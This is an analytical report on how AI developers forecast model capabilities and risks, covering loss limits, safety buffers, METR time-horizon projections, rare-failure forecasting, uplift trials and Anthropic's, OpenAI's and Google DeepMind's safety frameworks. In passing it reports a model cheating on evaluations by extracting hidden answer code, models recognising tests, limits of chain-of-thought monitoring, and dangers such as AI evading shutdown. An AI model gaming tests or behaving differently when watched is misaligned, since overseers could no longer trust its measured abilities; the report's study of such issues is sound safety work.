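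As evidence, Kaplan reports automated alignment audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. The scores, where lower means less misaligned behaviour, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Four models would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

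OpenAI, however, found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves chain-of-thought monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has shown which effect is larger. Both have a commercial interest in where the limit falls, so it would be better if somebody else compared the two effects.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when a limit ends. Developers would keep discovering better algorithms and save them for later. If the industry then relaxed the limit, or one company broke it, capability could quickly jump most of the way back to its old trend. Somebody could also steal or leak the unused methods. The recent record of slow progress would therefore be a poor guide for forecasting the next model. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's pretrained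 models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

They still support the limit because a temporary delay gives more time for safety work, and an imperfect standard can improve once it exists. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms, although that restriction would be much harder to check than a number measured at the end of a run.

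### Loss as one measure among several

Kaplan and Pachocki agree more than their exchange might suggest. Pachocki's proposal mentions "other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. Kaplan would also track a broad capability index after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how involved humans remain in it.

These measures become available at different times, so they suit different checkpoints. At the end of pretraining, the developer knows the loss and little else. If the loss is below an agreed level, the developer could be required to forecast the finished model's abilities and tighten security before reinforcement learning starts. A capability index can then show whether post-training has gone further than the forecast allowed for. In the table above, a rule triggered by either measure would have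 caught o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. It would also cause more false alarms, but these would create little extra work if the first response was only a forecast and a round of tests.

Kaplan also supports giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, including to unreleased models, which both companies have promised. He also endorses waiting some days after a new internal model finishes training before the company uses it for research on AI capabilities. A fixed delay doesn't require anyone to agree on a metric. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay, saying the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

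A shared limit would need much more detail before anyone could enforce it. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a developer had complied. The milestone for lifting the limit is also open to dispute, since a company could present almost any new monitoring tool as a successor to the old ones. The developers would have to settle both points in writing before the first of them reached the limit. OpenAI could reach it early in 2027 if its loss keeps falling at the recent rate.

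## Forecasts at the release decision

When a developer decides whether to release a model, it can test the finished model directly. It still needs a forecast, because the decision has to hold until the next review, which may be six months away, and the test covers only one model, a small number of requests and the tools available at the time.

Better tools can make a model more capable without changing its weights. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three basic tools, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The best public set-up for the same model solved 62.2%, so a review based on the lower figure would have missed almost half of the problems the model could solve. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI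 Risk Management*, say methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, especially for models whose abilities depend heavily on prompts, tools and the systems around them.

Wider use exposes rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. A test with 1,000 requests will miss this failure 99.9% of the time, but a service that handles a billion requests will give about 1,000 dangerous answers. The developer will usually have a stronger model in training, and its staff may start using that model before the next review.

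### Safety buffers

The simplest way to allow for progress between reviews is a safety buffer. The developer strengthens its safeguards when a model reaches an alarm score set below the dangerous level.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that stayed below the alarm threshold was supposed to need at least six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Anthropic planned to test again after each fourfold increase, so this buffer left a factor of 1.5 for errors and better elicitation. A comment under the post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the 2023 policy as saying that this buffer should make it rare for the company to have to withdraw a released model.

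To use such a buffer, someone has to forecast which test score corresponds to "six times", and if the forecast is wrong, the buffer may be too small. In the earlier example, a model scores 30% at a loss of 1.9. If models become dangerous at 50%, the same scaling law and S-curve put the alarm for a sixfold buffer at about 26%. But if the S-curve is actually twice as steep, a model that scores 26% will reach 50% after only a 2.4-fold increase, before the next test is due.

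In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area of risk to establish the sixfold buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason before it answered, so the scores may have been too low.

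Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and said that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" later. That was a fair judgement about 2024 models, but it made the buffer's safety depend on progress staying smooth. In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval between reviews from three months to six to avoid rushed testing, so any buffer then had to cover twice as much time.

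### Extending a trend to the next year

Forecasters can estimate how much progress a buffer must cover by extending the trend in past scores. In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of doing this, each starting from either a model's training compute or its release date. Some use an S-curve to predict a benchmark score directly from that input, while others first predict a general measure of ability and then use it to predict the score.

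They tried two general measures. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other was PC-1, a single number that captures as much as possible of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. Combining the two starting points with the three routes gave six methods.

To test them, the researchers sorted 38 existing models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the best models of their time, averaged over six benchmarks:

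| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

On both indirect routes, release date worked better than compute, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. Developers also still announce release dates, but most no longer disclose training compute. The best method used PC-1, which requires scores on many benchmarks, so the researchers chose the second-best method, from release date through Elo, for their real forecasts. Some test periods were only two months long, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate the method would be a year ahead.

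The researchers made two forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast, based on 17 models using the researchers' own simple tools, was 54%. The high-elicitation forecast, which also used the best public results, was 87%. The paper's list of contributions gives slightly different figures, 55% and 85%.

The low forecast was much too low, and the high forecast was about five points too high. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% with only a command line and a file editor, and 82.0% with extra compute on each problem. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% that November. The researchers also expected the best set-ups to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and simple set-ups not to reach it until January 2028. Claude Mythos Preview passed 90% in April 2026.

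Pimpale and colleagues warned that their data came almost entirely from models made before developers began training models to reason at length. That training seems to give models much of the benefit that once required a clever set-up. METR also suspects that developers train models directly on tasks much like those in SWE-bench Verified, which would raise scores faster than general ability. Forecasts for a release review should be based on the best set-up anyone has found, because a simple one can soon perform as well.

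The researchers were less certain about RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They expected models to match human experts around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much help to a developer planning safeguards.

### METR's projection for OpenAI's next models

METR has used a trend to judge models that did not yet exist. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, counted by how long a skilled person takes. METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results:

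chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is not a sharp limit on what a model can do. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an *h* of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. By this formula, the model would succeed at 20-hour tasks 42% of the time and fail one time in five at tasks of about 70 minutes.

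In November 2025, METR reviewed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and estimated its 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR was concerned about two dangers that can arise before a model's release: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that acquires its own resources and evades shutdown. It therefore also estimated how much progress OpenAI might make in the next six months.

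METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave one estimate of the model's horizon and one of how fast OpenAI's models had been improving, and METR used the two to project the horizon forward. It started the projections 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI already had a similar model in-house. It then took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for either danger, partly because agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

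Five months plus the 60-day allowance is about seven months. In that time, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to about 5 hours 24 minutes if it doubled every seven months, the long-run pace, or to about 9 hours if it doubled every four months, the faster recent pace. The rest of the gap to 13 hours 25 minutes comes from uncertainty about the starting point and the pace.

Comparing this with later results takes some care because METR changed its measurements. It introduced a larger set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the curve-fitting that had inflated recent horizons. On the new basis, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes, 46% longer than in the original review. Raising the projection by the same proportion gives a ceiling of about 20 hours. These are METR's later measurements:

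| Model | Developer | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | Probably at least 16 h |

OpenAI's released models stayed well below the ceiling on either basis. This is only weak evidence for the method, since a correct ceiling of this kind should hold 39 times out of 40. The projection did not cover Anthropic, whose Mythos Preview probably passed the original figure of 13 hours 25 minutes in the month METR had chosen. Anyone who took the projection as an industry-wide limit would have been too reassured.

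Nobody knows whether Mythos Preview also passed 20 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

### When the measurement itself is in doubt

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the estimate only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

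METR did not consider any of the three figures for Sol robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. The trend was first used to look beyond the test, but here METR relied on it because the test had failed. Anyone who forecasts a time horizon should specify beforehand how to count cheating, because that choice can put the result on either side of almost any threshold.

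Ordinary statistical choices also affect time horizon estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Replacing all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes also lowered its horizon, from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. The choice of tasks causes the most uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

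These differences could change a decision. Suppose a developer treats a horizon of 20 hours as dangerous and reviews its models every six months. If horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold between reviews, so the alarm should be set at about 7 hours. If they double every seven months, it can be set at 11 hours. With a horizon of 12 hours, Opus 4.6 would set off either alarm. If the public tasks were excluded, its horizon would only just reach the lower threshold and would fall almost four hours short of the higher one.

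Neither alarm allows for a break in the trend. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast how long a task models would be able to do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that the 50% horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra had probably reached 15 to 40 minutes by September 2026. That range includes the 30 minutes forecast for the end of the decade, more than three years later.

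Outsiders can't easily see such a break coming, so METR made its November projection conditional on no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in compute. It asked OpenAI for confidential information about its assumptions and hopes to use developers' plans in future reviews. A developer already knows whether its next model will use ten times the compute or a new training method, so it should be able to make a better projection than METR if it records the projection before the next model's results come in.

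### Failures too rare to appear in a test

The time horizon measures what a model can do. Before release, a developer also needs to know how often the model will do something it shouldn't, across far more requests than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating that frequency from a small sample.

For each test request, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will respond in the unwanted way, instead of waiting for failures to happen. If the unwanted response is a fixed piece of text, they can calculate its probability from the model's predictions for each token, even if the model never produces that text during the test. If the behaviour is defined more loosely, they have to sample many responses.

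They then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. They convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier requests. Among the riskiest requests, the scores follow roughly a straight line:

ln(share of requests that score above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of *n* requests, they set the share to 1/*n* and solve for ψ, which gives −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. They then convert ψ back into a probability.

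In this invented example, a developer has tested 1,000 requests:

| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces the dangerous answer | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Predicted |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Predicted |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | Predicted |

Each probability is a power of ten, starting with 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. The straight line means that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion, here a quarter, whenever the number of requests grows tenfold. The developer would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers in its test. But among a million requests, it should expect one that produces a dangerous answer about once in 340 tries. A user who found that request and repeated it 340 times would have a 63% chance of getting the answer.

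Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as helping to synthesise dangerous chemicals and acting to gain power. It worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as the forecasts were based on, and about 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough to show a developer which topics need a filter first, but less helpful when the forecast is close to the highest risk the developer will accept. In the example, if the exponent shrank by 30% at each later step instead of 25%, the last figure would be 1 in 114.

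The method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. Attackers search for wording that works and share it, so a forecast based on ordinary requests can badly understate the risk from attackers. A developer could make a separate forecast from requests written by its own red team, but outsiders may still invent better ones. The estimates can also be too low if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment.

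### Predicting how much a new model helps people

A model's dangerous answers do harm only if people can use them, so researchers run trials that compare people working with and without the model. Because these trials can take months, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the results for older models to predict the results for new ones.

They measure help with the uplift ratio *U*, which is the average performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't help, and a ratio of 2 means that people do twice as well with it. Their proposed formula predicts *U* from the model's benchmark scores, *B*₁ to *B*ₙ:

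*U* = β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + βₙ*B*ₙ

Researchers would estimate the β weights from past trials. A developer could then put a new version's benchmark scores into the formula and run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted ratio passed a preset level. Each risk would need its own benchmarks. Those for biology might include graduate-level exams and tests of how reliably the model follows instructions. Hacking might call for tests of general coding and exploit writing.

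Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted the formula, and there is little data to fit it to. They reviewed nine public evaluations, four of which don't report how many people took part. The review contains nine uplift ratios, which come from five of these evaluations, and the tasks differ between evaluations. Ratios also vary between trials of the same model. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, but a later Anthropic trial found a ratio of 1.5 for the same model on the same kind of task. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 1.7 in that later trial, so the difference between the two trials was three times the difference between the two models.

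Results follow a clearer pattern when the task stays the same. On a virus-reconstruction task, the ratio was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. These three results could support a rough guess about the next model's ratio on that task, but they are too few to estimate weights for several benchmarks.

Using a ratio also makes prediction harder. If people without the model score 40% on a task, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, but the formula has no such limit and could predict 4. If people without the model score zero and people with it score above zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. Forecasters could avoid both problems by predicting the score of people with the model and then comparing it with the score of people without it.

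Developers could collect better data by using the same tasks and recruiting similar participants for each generation of models. Until they do, they shouldn't skip the trial of a major new model because of a low prediction. A high prediction could still be useful, because the developer would know to start recruiting participants months before the planned release.

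## What developers' safety frameworks require

A developer can make forecasts at any of these points, but the law and its own safety framework determine whether it must. Companies write these frameworks themselves and revise them often. Anthropic put five versions into effect between February and July 2026. The table compares the latest of these, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), with the one in force a year earlier, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), and with the 2025 frameworks of seven other developers.

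| Framework | When a forecast enters | What the developer predicts | Number required? | Who acts on it | Must anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | After each full round of tests | Test results at the next round | No | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | When judging the pace of AI research | Whether AI will double the rate of progress | A doubling, but no probability | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Only the company's own safety goals |
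| OpenAI, 2025 | During development | Whether a model will reach the "Critical" level | No | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | When setting the alert score for a test | Whether a model could become dangerous before the next test | An alert score, but no probability | Internal safety councils | No |
| Meta, 2025 | Before and during development | How the model should compare with similar models | No | Senior leaders | No |
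| Microsoft, 2025 | During and after pretraining | Whether general ability points to dangerous skills | No | Executives responsible for AI governance | No |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Early in development | A first risk rating | A rating from 1 to 5 | Depends on the rating | No |
| Amazon, 2025 | No explicit forecast | Nothing | No | Senior leaders, on test results | No |
| xAI, 2025 | No explicit forecast | Nothing | Only for measured behaviour | Named risk owners, on test results | No |

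None of these companies has promised to state a probability that a model will become dangerous, or to compare such a forecast with the outcome. They do name the people who decide how to respond to a worrying test result, which a checkpoint requires.

### Anthropic's forecasting clause

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold safety buffer between a model whose test score raised an alarm and a dangerous model, and the size of that buffer depended on a forecast. The company also promised to define its tests for the next level of danger by the time it built models at the current level, to avoid having to invent them in a hurry.

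Anthropic dropped both promises within two years of making them. In October 2024 it replaced the buffer with "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. In March 2025 it withdrew the promise about the next level's tests, arguing that dangerous abilities don't naturally emerge in distinct levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

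By May 2025, a full assessment by Anthropic had four requirements, the last of which was forecasting. Anthropic had to map how someone could misuse the model, test for the necessary skills, and show that a realistic attacker couldn't get much more out of it. Then it had to make "informal forecasts" of how likely it was that further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round. A footnote divides this into estimates of how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and of performance on the same tasks when the next round began. Anthropic said it would aim to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk.

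The estimate about the same tasks was a good forecasting question because Anthropic already had the tasks and a first score, and it expected to test again within about six months. The next result would settle the forecast with almost no extra work. In the earlier example, a score of 30% rises to about 49% after a fourfold increase in effective compute. An analyst could have given an 80% interval of 40% to 60% and learned from the next test whether the score fell within it. But the policy didn't require an interval, a probability, or a later check of the forecast, so "scores will probably rise somewhat" would have satisfied it.

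The assessment as a whole was also a forecast, although Anthropic did not call it one. The company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold without surprising advances in techniques available to a moderately resourced group. It also had to allow for the possibility that someone would steal the model in the following months, or modify it with Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. If it couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

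This default was the strongest part of the 2025 policy because it put the burden of uncertainty on the developer. The weak point was the word "unlikely", which might mean 4% to one person and 40% to another. If a safeguard is worth building when the probability is 10%, only the second person would build it.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision. They had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, before a release. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer could also limit the next increase in training to less than the usual fourfold step until stronger safeguards were ready. This option tied a decision directly to a forecast, but the officer did not have to use it. In the example, a twofold step would raise the score only to about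 39%.

For AI research, Anthropic used a simpler early warning: the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks without help. It called this a "checkpoint", which is another sense of the word. Once a model reached it, the company would aim to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 security standard, which is designed to stop most non-state thieves. It would also start testing for the full threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. A marker like this gives warning without a forecast, as long as the easier ability reliably comes first.

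In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the full threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was sensible because the company no longer had to decide whether each model had crossed the threshold before writing the report.

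### The 2026 rewrite

Two weeks later, on February 24, Anthropic rewrote the policy and left out the forecasting clause. Version 3.4 mentions the informal estimates only in its list of past changes. The new text has no replacement for the aim of making forecasts good enough for risk judgments, though Anthropic said in 2024 that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

Anthropic presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The main new tool is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In each report, it has to describe its models' abilities and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. The report also includes plans for monitoring and reducing future risks, but Anthropic doesn't have to predict what its next model will be able to do.

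A report describes the company as it stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, readers may by then be relying on information that is seven months old. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These analyses give readers more recent information, but only after the model exists.

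Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in relevant capabilities and tendencies with scale as one limitation of its misalignment assessment. A rough probability of such a change before the next report would be useful. The report's headings give the likelihood of its main claims in words, calling one kind of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and mitigation of another risk "somewhat likely". Readers can't score these phrases for accuracy unless the company says what range of probabilities each one covers.

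Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to discuss whether decisions to use new models internally since the last report still seem reasonable in light of later information, and to list safety goals the company missed. This review of decisions would be more informative if the company had written down beforehand what it expected each model to do.

Anthropic must obtain outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the published version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewer then sees a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers examine the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, but they can check forecasts only if Anthropic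 chooses to include them.

### Forecasts about safeguards

Anthropic's most checkable predictions are now about its own safety work. They appear in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable. The goals are not firm commitments, but Anthropic has promised to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal just because it will miss it.

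One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match or beat everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date as January 1, 2027, and records that the company had "moderate confidence" of reaching it. Anthropic compared the method with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on October 6, nearly three months early.

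This has most of the parts of a checkpoint, including a dated prediction, a test of success and a published result, but it lacks a numerical probability. If "moderate confidence" meant 60%, the Brier score is 0.16, and if it meant 80%, the score is 0.04. Anthropic also judged the outcome itself. A public record of which safety deadlines were met is still useful, because Google's staff were most overconfident about whether projects would finish on time. One early finish is weak evidence about whether Anthropic has the same bias.

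Outsiders can learn from a Roadmap goal when a safeguard should be ready. To judge whether that is soon enough, they also need a forecast of when a model will require it, but the Roadmap's counterpart for capabilities was dropped along with the forecasting clause.

### The threshold Anthropic met by expectation

The rewritten policy still allows a forecast to trigger action at one important threshold, the one for automated AI research. A developer would meet it if its models became able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" a "dramatic acceleration" in progress caused by AI.

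Anthropic defines this acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress. In its example, compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models. AI must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

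That last condition dates from July 2026. Anthropic had been discussing how to treat steady overall progress that would have been far slower without AI. It decided that this would not meet the threshold, because other factors might keep slowing progress and offset the gains from AI. The threshold is meant to detect the start of AI rapidly improving itself, and the company admits that it has been hard to define.

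In its S-1, the document a US company files with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In the original, filed on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the November 2 version, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the November 10 version, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

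The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Acting on an expectation makes sense for this risk because benchmark results show how fast research was going when the company built the model, and by the time a faster trend is clear, the next models may be well into development. Waiting for proof also wouldn't have settled much. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the August report implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline. In Anthropic's example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference that no existing measurement could reliably detect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section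 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by July 15.

However, the November statement is hard to use as a forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or by when. If it had given a 70% chance of doubling the baseline rate on a named index by June 2027, anyone could check the forecast. Outsiders also can't see the reasoning behind the statement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models.

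Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That is a fair concern, but others could still check the forecasts later. The company could publish a cryptographic hash of the forecasts now and release the file in a year or two, when the numbers would be of little use to competitors.

The setting may also have influenced the statement. Companies have a legal reason to disclose risks in a share prospectus, and a forecast of rapid progress might attract investors as well as worry them. A pause would be expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the compute commitments in the amended filing at $895.4 billion. None of this shows that the judgement was wrong, but it is a good reason to want a second opinion from someone who has no financial stake in the company.

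### What the finding changed

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training. In its plan for this situation, the company promises ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems. It also promises internal jailbreak testing that outperforms its bug bounties, and externally reviewed Risk Reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, lists these among the things Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do.

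Anthropic did some of this work before the finding. It had launched the security research by April 2026, and it finished the jailbreak system, at least for chemical and biological weapons, five weeks before the November 10 filing. In these cases, the Roadmap led Anthropic to start on safeguards early, which is the purpose of a forecast.

The effect on outside review is less clear. A review is required when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but Anthropic based its finding on expected models and its overall pace. If no existing model has crossed the threshold, the company could argue that a review is still optional. In practice, METR had already reviewed the relevant part of the August report. Anthropic should still change the definition so that a finding based on expectation also triggers a review, because outsiders need the most help when the evidence is unpublished forecasts.

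The policy makes a stricter commitment for when Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. If Anthropic has developed or will "imminently" develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. To apply this rule, Anthropic has to forecast both its own models and its competitors'. The rule doesn't apply if Anthropic is unsure about its competitors. This reverses the default of the 2025 policy, under which doubt about a model's abilities obliged Anthropic to add safeguards.

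Anthropic said in the November 10 filing that it was still evaluating what the finding meant and would report further. The plan for this threshold does not mention the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, which its chief executive announced on November 30. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company intends to publish policy proposals on the speed of AI research by January 15, 2027.

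### OpenAI's "forecasted" risks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, gave forecasts a more direct role. It rated each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. If a model reached the high level before safeguards, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company would not release it until safeguards had brought the risk down to medium. If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach the critical level, it promised to have enough safeguards ready by then.

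A forecast could therefore delay a release or require work during training, even before a bad test result. But "forecasted to reach" had no probability attached, so staff who gave a model a 20% chance of becoming critical could not tell whether the promise applied.

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI simplified the levels to High and Critical. It kept the wording about forecasts for Critical models, which need safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release them. High models mainly need safeguards before release, so a late test can be enough to comply. OpenAI may well forecast these abilities anyway, since it would otherwise risk finishing a model it can't sell. But a company that forecasts for its own planning can keep its predictions private, which prevents others from checking their accuracy.

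At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI could improve this arrangement without changing who decides by having each member write down a probability before the group's discussion. The leaders would then see whether the group was divided, and the group could later learn which members forecast best.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

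Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, defines capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. For each level, the company sets a lower alert score, meant to show that a model might reach the level before the next round of tests. When a model passes the alert score, the company prepares a response plan.

An alert score saves time during testing because the company has already argued about the future when choosing the score. The people running the test only have to compare two numbers, and they don't have to have that argument under pressure from a launch date. In 2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google DeepMind's alert score for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. The company said that a later version might reach that level within months and that it was speeding up its work on safeguards.

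An alert score depends on a forecast of how quickly scores will rise, which is easy to forget once the alert score is in place. In the earlier example of the sixfold buffer, an alarm at 26% is too late if scores rise twice as steeply as expected. Google DeepMind says it may test more often, or change the alert score, if progress is too fast for its buffer. To know when that is necessary, the company should record how soon it expects a model to go from the alert score to the critical level. It could then compare that estimate with what happens to each model that sets off the alarm.

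False alarms are also hard to recognise under this system. If a model passes the alert score but its successor stays below the critical level, the alert may have been wrong, or it may have been a reasonable warning of something that had a 30% chance of happening. Without a stated probability, nobody can tell which, even after many alerts.

### The other large developers

Meta comes closest to making predictions before development. Under its 2025 framework, it sets expectations for a new model based on similar models, then monitors results during training and runs further tests if they exceed those expectations. This is good practice even without probabilities, because a model that beats expectations on ordinary tasks may also do so on dangerous ones.

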